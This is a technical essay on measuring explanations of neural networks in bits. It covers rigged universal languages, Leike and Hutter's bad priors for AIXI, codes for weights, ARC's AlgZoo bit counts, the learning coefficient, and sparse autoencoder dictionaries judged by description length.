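A universal language can still be rigged to give a chosen string a short description. In an example from *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010), the string s is the result of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary universal computer, U_nice, the shortest program for s almost certainly has about a million bits. A second computer, U_bad, prints s when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, U_bad runs the rest as U_nice would. U_bad is universal because it can run any U_nice program with a 1 added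 to the front, but the complexity of s on U_bad is 1 bit.

Suppose that s encodes one explanation and that its rival takes 1,000 bits on U_nice. The rival is shorter by about 999,000 bits on U_nice, but on U_bad it takes 1,001 bits and the explanation encoded by s takes 1. This reversal is consistent with the theorem because an interpreter for U_bad written for U_nice has to contain s, so c is about a million bits. The example also shows that the margin c + d is close to the best possible.

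Adding a one-bit term for "always outputs TRUE", which only restates the circuit's behaviour, is a trick of the same kind. The trick is hardly necessary, because any universal language can define the phrase with a short program that runs through the inputs and checks each output. The real explanation, that one half is a negated copy of the other, also has a short definition. The two lengths probably differ by much less than the theorem's constants, so we can't use the theorem to show that the real explanation beats the restatement. To exclude the restatement, we need a rule about what an explanation must derive from the gates, and choosing a universal language doesn't supply one.

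Philosophers met this problem in the theory of laws of nature. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983) defends the view that the laws are the regularities in the system of truths about the world that best balances simplicity against strength. But simplicity depends on vocabulary. For any theory, we can introduce a predicate F that applies to all the things in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing else. The theory then reduces to one axiom, "everything is F". If F may be a primitive term, every theory is as simple as possible, so balancing simplicity against strength is pointless.

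Lewis's remedy is to restrict the primitive vocabulary to predicates for perfectly natural properties, such as those physicists study. To apply it to neural networks, we would need to know which properties of networks are natural, and Lewis's account suggests that we couldn't find out in advance. He holds that physicists discover natural properties while discovering laws, and that they have an excellent reason to believe in a new one if no satisfactory system of laws can do without it. If features of networks are like this, researchers would have to search for the vocabulary and the short explanations together. That need not be circular, because a useful term can shorten the explanations of many networks, whereas F shortens only the theory it was made for.

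Lewis also mentions an alternative from Richard Montague, who defined determinism relative to a vocabulary and left the vocabulary unspecified. Lewis attributes this to a logician's duty to stay neutral on metaphysics. A surprise score reported with the name of its language would likewise be relative to that language.

### Charging for the language

An obvious reply to rigged languages is to count the bits needed to describe the language too. Describing U_bad on U_nice takes about a million bits. Adding the one bit for s on U_bad gives a total of about a million and one, so rigging the language saves nothing.

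Counting the bits needed to specify the language works only because U_nice is the base language used for the count. An interpreter followed by a program is itself a program in the base language, so counting these bits is equivalent to using the base language throughout. Someone could choose a different base that specifies U_bad in 1 bit, which would make the total for s 2 bits. Counting the bits needed to specify the base requires a further language, and that choice has the same problem.

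Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider a stricter test that requires short interpreters in both directions between a candidate machine and a reference machine. They object that this only shifts the problem to choosing the reference machine. Their results also suggest that a machine can pass the test and still behave badly.

Those results concern AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter choose some computable policy, which could be "do nothing", and construct a universal machine that gives nearly all of the weight to one environment. This environment behaves as the agent would otherwise expect while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any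 departure from it. On this machine, AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that the penalty isn't real.

The interpreters for this machine can be short. With ε at one thousandth of the maximum reward, running the reference machine on the rigged one takes at most 10 extra bits. The interpreter for running the rigged machine on the reference machine needs little more than descriptions of the reference machine, the policy and ε, and "do nothing" is a short policy. Another of their machines scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, which makes every policy equally good for an agent with a limited lifetime. This machine is easier to rule out because none of its programs is shorter, in bits, than the agent's lifetime in steps.

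A bad choice of universal machine does limited damage to prediction. When Solomonoff's universal prior predicts a computable sequence, the number of mistakes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the machine changes this bound only by a constant. Each mistake provides evidence against the prior, but a bad prior can stop AIXI from collecting such evidence, so AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

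Choosing between two complete explanations of a network resembles AIXI's case more than the predictor's, although Leike and Hutter prove nothing about explanations of networks. No further output can distinguish the two explanations, so any bias the language has toward one of them is permanent.

### The search for a natural machine

If one universal machine were the natural one, we could use it to count the bits needed to specify a description language, and the regress would end. Müller tried to define naturalness by how computers emulate one another. U_bad needs only one bit to emulate U_nice, while U_nice needs a million bits to emulate U_bad. Perhaps unnatural computers are generally hard to emulate.

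He turned this into a random walk. Fixing the first bit of a universal computer's program gives another computer, which handles any further input as the original would with that bit in front. For at least one of the two possible bits, the new computer is also universal. The walk moves to that computer, or picks one of the two at random if both are universal, and then repeats the step. A walk that starts at U_bad always moves to U_nice first, because a 0 leaves a computer that can only print s, but a walk from U_nice will hardly ever reach U_bad. If the walk had stable long-run frequencies, they could be used as weights to average complexities over all computers, and the results would not depend on anyone's choice of computer.

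Müller proved that there are no such frequencies. He constructed a sequence of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which M_i reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal computer, and otherwise into the next computer in the sequence. The chance of moving on is 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂ and 7/8 at M₃. The product of all these chances is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least that chance of following the sequence forever. Since a walk from any universal computer can reach M₁, this is enough to rule out stable frequencies for the whole set.

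Some smaller sets of computers do have stable frequencies. Müller describes sets in which a particular string of bits resets every computer to the same one, which stops the walk from escaping. But someone has to choose the string and the computer it resets to. Müller also proved that no such set can be uniquely natural. If we relabel the outputs of every computer in the set by the same computable one-to-one rule, we get a set with equally stable frequencies. For many such rules, the new set is different from the original, and different strings are simple in it.

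A stricter definition of a good language doesn't rule out any complexity measure either. Kolmogorov required only that a language be optimal, meaning that no other language beats it by more than a constant. Solomonoff's condition is stronger, requiring that the language be able to run any other language's programs after a fixed prefix. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal language there is one of Solomonoff's kind that gives every string the same complexity. In his later *Law without law* (2017), Müller follows the usual practice of fixing an arbitrary universal machine.

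Müller goes beyond his theorems when he concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. He argues that relabelling outputs amounts to renaming the things the strings describe. To assign a complexity to the state of a gas, we first have to write the state as a string, and we could list the positions before or after the velocities. Similarly, we could list a network's weights by layer or by neuron, and in different number formats. The argument is convincing if there is no good reason to prefer one computable encoding over another. For networks, such a reason would have to come from facts about networks, because the theory of computation provides no basis for choosing between the encodings.

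## Describing weights: scale, precision and symmetry

The gates in Hilton's circuit come from a short list, so an explanation can name each one exactly. Weights are real numbers, which can take infinitely many digits to state exactly, so an explanation has to round each weight or give a range that contains it.

### The price of a real number

Suppose that weights in the reference class have probability density p. A weight falls in a narrow interval of width δ around the value w with probability of about p(w)δ, so it takes about

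−log2(p(w)δ) bits

to state that it does. Halving the interval adds 1 bit. The density can matter much more, as these prices for a weight stated to the nearest 0.01 show:

| Density of weights | A weight of 0.5 | A weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 0, standard deviation 1 | 8.2 bits | 19.5 bits |
| Bell curve around 0, standard deviation 10 | 11.3 bits | 11.4 bits |

Changing the units does not by itself change the number of bits needed to describe the weights. If we multiply every weight by 1,000, the density falls by a factor of 1,000 and the interval widens by the same factor, so their product stays the same. But if we keep two decimal places in the new units, we state each weight 1,000 times more precisely, which takes about 10 more bits per weight.

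The Bayesian information criterion contains one answer to the question of how precise to be. A finer statement of a weight takes more bits but leaves less surprise in the data. Near the best value, a rounding error of δ typically adds an amount proportional to δ² to the surprise of each data point, say kδ² bits. With n data points, the part of the total that depends on δ is

log2(1/δ) + nkδ²

This is smallest when δ² = 1/(2kn ln 2). The best δ is therefore proportional to 1/√n, and log2(1/δ) equals (1/2) log2(n) plus a constant. The (1/2) log2(n) term is the criterion's penalty for each parameter, about 6.6 bits with 10,000 data points and 10 bits with a million. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes the corresponding code, which rounds every parameter to a rectangular grid with a spacing proportional to 1/√n.

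This answer depends on the number of data points, and the behaviour being explained in surprise accounting may not involve a fixed number. ARC often wants to explain a network's accuracy over infinitely many possible inputs. The explainer then has to set the precision using something else, such as the network's error rate.

### Codes for whole networks

Researchers measured weights in bits long before surprise accounting. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp used a code in which the sender transmits a randomly drawn weight instead of a fixed one. The sender draws it from a distribution β, which is wide if the network works with a rough value and narrow if it needs an exact one. Stating the result takes −log2(α(w)δ) bits, where α is the prior. But the sender can use part of another message to make the draw, and the receiver gets those −log2(β(w)δ) bits back. The net price is

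log2(β(w)/α(w))

The interval δ has cancelled, so the width of β now sets the precision. If α is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and β is centred on 0.5, describing a weight takes 6.1 bits on average when β has a standard deviation of 0.01, and 2.8 bits when its standard deviation is 0.1. The prior α is still a free choice. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), the sender and receiver agree on it beforehand.

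Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several codes on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They counted the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the images. Without a network, each label takes log2(10) bits.

| Code | Bits for the labels | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| No network | 199,000 | 10% |
| Weights as 32-bit numbers | more than 8.6 million | 98.4% |
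| Compressed weights | more than 400,000 | 98.4% |
| Weights confined to a random subspace | more than 9,280 | 90% |
| Randomly drawn weights (Hinton and van Camp's method) | 22,200 | 98.2% |
| Prequential code | 4,100 | 99.5% |

The rows don't all describe the same network, because for each of the last two codes Blier and Ollivier chose the network that gave the shortest total. The three "more than" figures also count only the weights. Even so, the shortest and longest codes differ by a factor of about 2,000, and under two of the codes a network with over 98 percent accuracy has a longer total than using no network.

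In the prequential code, the sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. After the sender transmits a batch of labels, both train on it, and the network's predictions let the sender encode the next batch in fewer bits. Both end up with the same trained network, so the sender never has to transmit the weights. They add to the total only through the extra bits needed while the network is still learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses those extra bits to estimate the description length of the final network, measuring them as the area between the falling loss curve and the level where the loss settles.

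*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this idea. The extra bits give an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights if the prior is the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces on those inputs. This prior is much less arbitrary, but it would be an awkward reference class for surprise accounting. If most networks in the class have learned the same task, good performance is unsurprising from the start and leaves little to explain.

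All of these codes transmit enough information to reproduce a network's predictions, but an explanation can specify much less about a weight, perhaps only that it is positive.

### Rescaling a neuron

The smallest network that the Alignment Research Center works through in *AlgZoo* has ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and scores each position. The position of the second-largest number, here the smaller one, should get the higher score. Each of the network's two hidden neurons adds up its weighted inputs and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Two input weights, u₁ and u₂, connect the incoming number to the neurons. Four recurrent weights carry the neurons' values from one step to the next, and four output weights turn the final values into scores.

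Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number k multiplies its output by k. We can therefore multiply all the weights into a neuron by k and divide all the weights out of it by k without changing any of the network's scores. (A neuron's recurrent weight to itself counts as both, so it stays the same.) With k = 1,000, an outgoing weight of 0.5 becomes 0.0005. A language that rounds every weight to the nearest 0.01 would round this to 0, and the description would no longer be of a working network.

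ARC removes this freedom by "standardizing" the network. It rescales each neuron until both input weights are +1 or −1, and counts no bits for this. The scaling factors depend on the weights, but the procedure works for any network whose input weights are nonzero, so its success is not surprising.

Standardizing also changes which statements are short. Let W₂₁ be the recurrent weight from neuron 1 to neuron 2. Its standardized value is W₂₁|u₁|/|u₂|, so "this entry exceeds 1" is a statement about three of the original weights:

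W₂₁ × |u₁| > |u₂|

If W₂₁ = 3, u₁ = 0.8 and u₂ = −1.5, the standardized value is 1.6 and the inequality holds. A language that can only compare single raw weights with constants cannot state this inequality. An explainer could use three statements that together guarantee it, such as W₂₁ > 2.5, |u₁| > 0.7 and |u₂| < 1.6. But these exclude many networks for which the inequality holds, so they are more surprising than the inequality itself.

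We could also choose different units from ARC's, rescaling the neurons until the output weights had a fixed size instead, without changing what the network computes. "This entry exceeds 1" would then be a different fact about the network. The explainer's choice of standard form therefore determines which comparisons are short to write in the language.

### Forty bits for ten weights

After standardizing, ARC finds that the input weights are +1 and −1. Each neuron's recurrent weight to itself lies between −1 and 0, and each recurrent weight to the other neuron is at least 1. Write −a and −d for the weights from neurons 1 and 2 to themselves, c for the weight from neuron 1 to neuron 2, and b for the weight from neuron 2 to neuron 1. Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first's. The signs of the output weights make it

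Δ = q × (neuron 2) − p × (neuron 1)

where p and q are positive. The network is right if Δ is negative whenever x₁ > x₀ and positive whenever x₁ < x₀.

Suppose that x₀ is positive. After the second number, neuron 1 holds ReLU(x₁ − ax₀) and neuron 2 holds ReLU(cx₀ − x₁). There are three cases:

- If x₁ is above cx₀, only neuron 1 is active, and Δ = p(ax₀ − x₁).
- If x₁ is between ax₀ and cx₀, both are active, and Δ = (pa + qc)x₀ − (p + q)x₁.
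- If x₁ is below ax₀, only neuron 2 is active, and Δ = q(cx₀ − x₁).

Since a is at most 1 and c is at least 1, Δ has the right sign whenever only one neuron is active. When both are active, Δ has the right sign for every input only if pa + qc equals p + q. The three cases for negative x₀ are similar, but they require pb + qd to equal p + q. In the trained network, both equalities hold to within about 1 part in 2¹¹. For inputs drawn from a bell curve, this implies an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

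ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude. It counts another 4 bits for checking whether x₀ or x₁ has the larger coefficient in each of the four cases with one active neuron. The two near-equalities take about 11 bits each. The deductions in between add no bits and almost no surprise remains, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the selection done by training.

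Each of these figures depends on an assumption about the reference class. A sign takes 1 bit if positive and negative weights are equally common and the signs are independent. A magnitude check takes 1 bit if half of all standardized recurrent weights exceed 1. A near-equality takes 11 bits if the ratio of the two coefficients varies so widely across networks that only about one in 2,048 comes this close to equality.

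Four of the bits seem to count facts that ARC has already counted. When only neuron 1 is active and x₀ is positive, the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ are pa and p. Comparing them is the same as comparing a with 1, which ARC has already done in its first 14 checks. The other three comparisons repeat the checks on b, c and d. Since ARC counts no bits for deductions, these four comparisons should add none, and the total should be 36.

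The explanation can also rely on weaker facts, as it could for the circuit. The input weights only need opposite signs, because it doesn't matter which neuron we call neuron 1. A neuron's weight to itself can be positive or negative as long as it is at least −1, which has a probability of 3/4 under ARC's odds. Δ depends only on the difference between each neuron's two output weights, so the explanation needs only two signs instead of four.

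| Facts about the network | ARC's count | Weaker facts |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the input weights | 2 | 1 |
| Signs and magnitudes of each neuron's weight to itself | 4 | 0.8 |
| Signs and magnitudes of the weights between neurons | 4 | 4 |
| Signs of the output weights | 4 | 2 |
| Comparisons with one active neuron | 4 | 0 |
| Near-equalities with both neurons active | 22 | 22 |
| Total | 40 | 29.8 |

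The saving of about 10 bits requires a language that can express "not below −1" and a direct comparison between two output weights. Most of the saving disappears if the language can express only the sign of each weight and whether its magnitude exceeds 1.

### Other prices for the same weights

ARC assigns even odds to whether a weight's magnitude exceeds 1. This is convenient, but large weights could well be rarer. Two of the four recurrent weights have magnitudes above 1. If only one in eight standardized weights were that large, the four magnitude checks would take 6.4 bits instead of 4.

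Even odds are also hard to derive from a simple prior on the raw weights. If each raw weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the four checks take about 6.1 bits, 5 of them for the two weights between neurons. A large input weight on neuron 1 makes c larger and b smaller, so they rarely both exceed 1. Standardizing adds no bits, but the reference class needs the same change of units as the weights, which makes independent raw weights dependent.

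The near-equalities are more sensitive. Suppose the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two coefficients follows a bell curve centered on 0. With a standard deviation of 1, a match to within 1 part in 2¹¹ takes 11.3 bits, close to ARC's figure. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio is usually near 1, so the match takes only 8 bits. The total for both near-equalities then falls from 22.7 bits to 16.

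A language that favours small whole numbers can account for an equality in very few bits. ARC used its analysis to build by hand a network that gets every input right and whose ten weights are all +1 or −1. In that network, pa + qc and p + q are exactly equal, as sums of small whole numbers often are. If each of the two equalities holds in one network in four, each takes 2 bits instead of 11, and ARC's total falls from about 40 bits to about 22.

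However, the trained network doesn't quite fit this language. It gets about one input in 13,000 wrong, so an explanation that asserts exact equality would be false. To give it the shorter description, the language needs a category for networks that only come very close to equality. The trained weights don't have to be close to whole numbers either. With a = d = 0.5, b = c = 1.5 and p = q, the network is also right on every input. Ten bits are enough to specify the hand-built network if every weight must be +1 or −1, but that is a different network from the trained one, with nearly the same behaviour.

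### Networks with 32 and 432 weights

Checking every case works for the smallest network because it has only six cases, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. The Alignment Research Center points out that for a much deeper network, the checks would take far more bits than the weights.

The next network has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reduces the number of checks by using approximate symmetries, where different parts of the network do nearly the same thing, so one check can stand for several. ARC cites notes on this network by George Robinson and Jacob Hilton. Hilton's notes give two estimates of its accuracy, which use different symmetries and different amounts of computation. ARC found that it could roughly match the efficiency of random sampling. It thinks it "more-or-less"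 has a full understanding by the standard of surprise accounting, but is less sure than for the ten-weight network. The analysis let ARC build an improved version by hand, with 99.99 percent accuracy.

Stating that two weights are approximately symmetric, matching to within 1 part in 16, takes about 4 bits when weights vary freely. The symmetry is therefore worth including only if it replaces more than 4 one-bit checks. In a language designed for weights that are often symmetric, it could be worth including even if it replaced far fewer checks.

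The network with 432 weights finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC has only partly explained it, working out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one (or 0, if none was positive), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on these two. Neurons 1 and 6 each compute a maximum that leaves out one earlier number, then subtract the latest number. ARC also built a network by hand that computes all ten such leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99 percent accuracy, but it needs 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one.

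The findings about the five neurons depend heavily on which weights are close to zero. Of the 80 recurrent weights that lead into these neurons, ARC treats 68 as approximately zero because they lie outside the small circuits it describes. If a description language divides weight values into 16 equally likely bands, one of which is "approximately zero", then stating that all 68 weights are in that band takes 272 bits. If the language instead assigns that band a probability of 90 percent, the same statement takes about 10 bits.

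Because of the Kraft inequality, the second language's shorter descriptions of some weights require longer descriptions of others. It uses about 3 more bits than the first language to specify the band of each weight outside the zero band. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, so a language that suits the five neurons ARC understands could require more bits to explain the rest.

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, one reader described the activity of four neurons with a simple formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The formula had a reported R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), which fell to about 0.95 for some subsets. Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the network reached 100 percent accuracy when he set all but the two largest inputs to zero. Both results came from watching the network run. Someone replied, asking Keane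 to derive the correlations from the weights instead, which a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy would require.

ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough, and considers a full understanding, measured in bits, even harder to achieve. Hilton compares ARC's later estimates for networks with random weights to the base case of a proof by induction, and trained networks to the inductive step.

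### The learning coefficient

In the ten-weight network, accuracy depends on the two near-equalities holding very precisely. The weights can change in eight other directions, at least by small amounts, without reducing accuracy. Stating all ten weights to 1 part in 2¹¹ would take about 110 bits, whereas stating only the near-equalities takes 22.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this kind of freedom. Take a point where the loss is at a minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε, leaving aside a slowly varying logarithmic factor,

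V(ε) ≈ C × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If weights are uniformly distributed over some region, landing in this smaller volume carries about λ log2(1/ε) bits of surprise, plus a constant. For a model with d parameters in which every direction matters, λ is d/2. Neural networks have directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss, so λ can be much smaller.

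Urdshals and colleagues use the theory to replace the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. They prove that a two-part code exists whose excess length over a code based on the data's true distribution grows like λ log2(n) instead of (d/2) log2(n). The code gives short descriptions to predictions that many settings of the weights produce, so the architecture in effect determines the prior.

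The coefficient λ does not depend on the units or coordinates we use for the weights. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes near the minimum by factors that stay between two positive limits, so it changes C but not λ. Replacing the uniform distribution with any smooth density that is positive around the minimum has the same effect. Rescaling a neuron or choosing a different standard form for the network therefore can't change the leading term of the bit count.

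For the ten-weight network, we can measure the error by the sum of the squares of the two mismatches, pa + qc − p − q and pb + qd − p − q. In the plane of these two mismatches, the settings with an error of at most ε form a disc of radius √ε. The disc's area is proportional to ε, so V(ε) is too, and λ is 1. Mismatches of about 2⁻¹¹ correspond to an ε of about 2⁻²², so λ log2(1/ε) comes to 22 bits, the same number ARC counts for the near-equalities.

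ARC's other 18 bits, for signs, magnitudes and comparisons, belong to the constant, which the theory does not determine. The constant would be unimportant if the network were accurate to one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but at the actual accuracy of one part in 2¹¹ it is nearly half of the score. The invariance also fails for the language that favours whole numbers. Unlike any smooth density, that language gives exact equality a positive probability, so the number of bits counted for a near-equality stops growing as the match gets closer.

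The theory is also hard to apply to large networks, because nobody can calculate λ for them exactly. Urdshals and colleagues estimated it at many points during the training of the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer evenly spaced values until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with higher estimates generally needed more values, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training (R² of at least 0.98).

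The estimates are only in the hundreds. The paper's formula for bits per weight, roughly (λ/d) log2(1/ε), gives less than a millionth of a bit for the largest model. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the values are unrealistic and vary with the settings of the estimation method. The experiment supports using the estimates to compare stages of training within one model, but they can't yet be used to count the bits needed to describe a network.

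Even an exact value of λ could not be used to rank two explanations of the same network. λ is a property of the network and its loss, so it is the same for an explanation that lists cases and one based on a symmetry. With a smooth reference class, λ determines how fast the lowest possible score grows as the behaviour becomes more exact. How close an explanation comes to that score depends on the statements it can use, which for networks with more than a few dozen weights are usually about features rather than single weights.

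## Describing features and components

The most common tool for listing a network's features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. At each layer, a language model computes a list of them for every token (a word or part of a word). In GPT-2 small, the list has 768 numbers. Here, "an activation" means the whole list for one token.

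A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of M entries, each a list of numbers as long as an activation. To rebuild an activation, it selects k entries, where k is much smaller than M, multiplies each by a strength, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum comes close to the original activation. Researchers then read the texts on which an entry is active and try to work out what the entry represents.

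### The autoencoder as a code

We can also use the autoencoder to send activations to someone else. The sender transmits which k entries are active and how strongly, and the receiver looks them up in the dictionary and adds them together. There are C(M, k) ways to choose k entries from M. If each strength takes b bits, one activation takes

log2 C(M, k) + kb bits

The receiver also needs the dictionary. If each activation has d numbers, the dictionary takes M × d × b bits, which the sender can spread over all N activations. The rebuilt activations are approximate, but if two dictionaries give the same error, we can leave it out of the comparison.

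Suppose that two dictionaries rebuild GPT-2's activations equally well, with d = 768 and b = 8:

| | 4,096 entries, 32 active | 65,536 entries, 16 active |
|---|---|---|
| Which entries are active | 266 bits | 212 bits |
| Their strengths | 256 bits | 128 bits |
| Total per activation | 522 bits | 340 bits |
| The dictionary | 25 million bits | 403 million bits |

The larger dictionary saves 182 bits per activation but takes 377 million more bits to send. It therefore gives the shorter total code only if there are more than about 2.1 million activations.

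Halving the precision to b = 4 hardly changes the break-even point. It falls to about 1.6 million activations, as the codes shrink to 394 and 276 bits per activation and the gap between the dictionaries shrinks to 189 million bits. Changing only one of the two precisions moves it further. It is about 1.0 million with 4 bits for the numbers in the dictionary and 8 for the strengths, and about 3.2 million with the two precisions swapped.

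If the dictionary's bits aren't counted, the larger dictionary gives a shorter description from the first activation, and an even larger one may do better. At the extreme, every activation has its own dictionary entry, and with 300 million activations, identifying an entry takes only about 28 bits. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes the same limit, in which every input gets its own feature. Counting the dictionary's bits removes the advantage, because each activation then needs an entry of 6,144 bits, as many as it takes to send the activation directly. The first term of total surprise removed the advantage of copying the record of coin tosses in the same way.

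To use this code in surprise accounting, we need a value for N. For a fixed set of texts, N is the number of tokens. For an average over all possible inputs, N has no obvious value, just as the precision of weights has none. If we let N grow without limit, the dictionary's contribution to the description length becomes negligible.

Hilton suggested counting the free parameters of a learned model of the activations, which means counting the whole dictionary once. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and about 124 million weights, which take 2.0 billion bits at 16 bits each. Giving each layer a dictionary of 65,536 entries would take 4.8 billion bits in total, so quoting the weights would be shorter. With 4,096 entries per dictionary, the total would be 0.3 billion bits.

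### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey score sparse autoencoders this way in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). They note that Trenton Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that entropy, a related measure of information, "bounces" at dictionary sizes that match the true number of features in synthetic data. In *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011), Ramirez and Sapiro applied the minimum description length principle to older kinds of dictionary, because the dictionary's size and the number of active entries strongly affect how well such methods work.

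Ayonrinde and colleagues first fix how much error is acceptable. They train autoencoders of different sizes that stay within this limit, round the feature strengths as coarsely as it allows, and choose the autoencoder with the shortest code for its activations. They leave out the bits needed to describe the dictionary because, with enough data, these become negligible per activation.

For GPT-2 small, they compare two extremes with an existing autoencoder that has 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active on average. The autoencoder takes 1,405 bits per token, with 7 bits for the strength of each active entry. (Their formula, k(b + log2 M), includes bits for the order in which the active entries are listed. Without those, the figure is about 1,100.) One extreme, sending the 768 numbers directly, takes 5,376 bits.

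The other extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this because it multiplies the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits needed to name the entry. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The autoencoder still has the shortest code, but its advantage over this dictionary falls from a factor of 10 to 1.4.

Even that comparison depends on including every possible sequence. A dictionary of only the activations in the data would need far fewer bits per token than the autoencoder, as in the 28-bit example. To rule out such a dictionary, we have to count its bits or require the autoencoder to work on new data. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend measuring the error on test data when the dataset is small.

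They also tried the method on MNIST, the handwritten digits that Blier and Ollivier used. All the autoencoders they compared had the same error on test images, and each strength took about 5 bits. Small dictionaries with many active entries learned fragments of digits, and very large ones learned shapes close to whole digits. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest code, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging because the score contains no information about strokes.

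However, the dictionary's share is not negligible for a dataset this small. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an entry takes 3,920 bits at 5 bits per pixel. A dictionary of 1,000 entries therefore adds about 65 bits per image across the 60,000 training images. Counting these bits would favour smaller dictionaries than the one Ayonrinde and colleagues selected, and might favour fragments over strokes.

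Later work changed what the code contains. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) uses a penalty that concentrates activity on a small part of the dictionary. On a set of small photographs, this penalty gave a lower error with fewer entries than the usual sparsity penalty, which implies a shorter total description, according to the paper. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* makes each entry either on or off, so the code doesn't need to include strengths. According to the paper, this could make the best dictionary too large to be practical to train.

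### Features that merge or absorb one another

Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement they call independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. With 25,000 entries there are about 312 million pairs, and nobody could keep track of how they all interact. The requirement rules out some decoders that might compress activations further. It also means that the length of a code in bits is the sum of the lengths for each feature on its own.

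This way of counting can decide which dictionary wins. Suppose that features A and B are each present in 10 percent of tokens. One dictionary has an entry for each. Another has three entries, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The dictionary with three entries always has fewer active at a time, so training for sparsity favours it. The bits per token depend on how often A and B occur together:

| A and B occur together in | Entries for A and B | Entries for "A only", "B only" and "both" | Either dictionary, coded jointly |
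|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (chance) | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 5% of tokens | 0.938 | 0.859 | 0.848 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that description length can limit unwanted merging, since the merged entry shortens the description only if A and B are correlated strongly enough. With these frequencies, it starts to save bits once they occur together in about 2.5 percent of tokens. But the two dictionaries record exactly the same facts, and if the sender may code features jointly, both need the same number of bits, as the last column shows. Apart from the bits needed for the extra entry, their description lengths differ only because each feature must have its own code.

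A related problem arises when one feature implies another. Every bird is an animal, so an "animal" entry and a "bird" entry should both be active on the word "sparrow". An autoencoder can use one fewer active entry by building the animal direction into "bird" and leaving "animal" for other animals. David Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption in 2024. Someone who looked only at the "animal" entry would wrongly conclude that the network does not treat sparrows as animals.

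If 10 percent of tokens are about animals and half of those are about birds, the options compare as follows:

| Dictionary and code | Active entries per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", coded separately | 0.15 | 0.755 |
| "Bird" and "other animal", coded separately | 0.10 | 0.573 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if "animal" is active | 0.15 | 0.569 |

Optimizing for sparsity favors absorption here, and so does minimizing description length if each feature is coded separately. The natural pair of entries has the shorter description only in a language that can express "bird only if animal". Ayonrinde and colleagues show that such a code is always shorter than the one with absorption, and they suggest building autoencoders with this tree structure. The difference in this example is 0.004 bits per token.

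### Dictionaries of different sizes

If networks had one correct set of features, we might expect a large enough autoencoder to find it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. They compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

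One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to add entries to it from a larger dictionary, one at a time. An entry that lowers the reconstruction error supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while an entry that raises it usually repeats something already there. In one comparison, 657 of the larger dictionary's 1,536 entries had no close counterpart among the 768 entries in the smaller one. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary therefore lacked some features and described others too coarsely.

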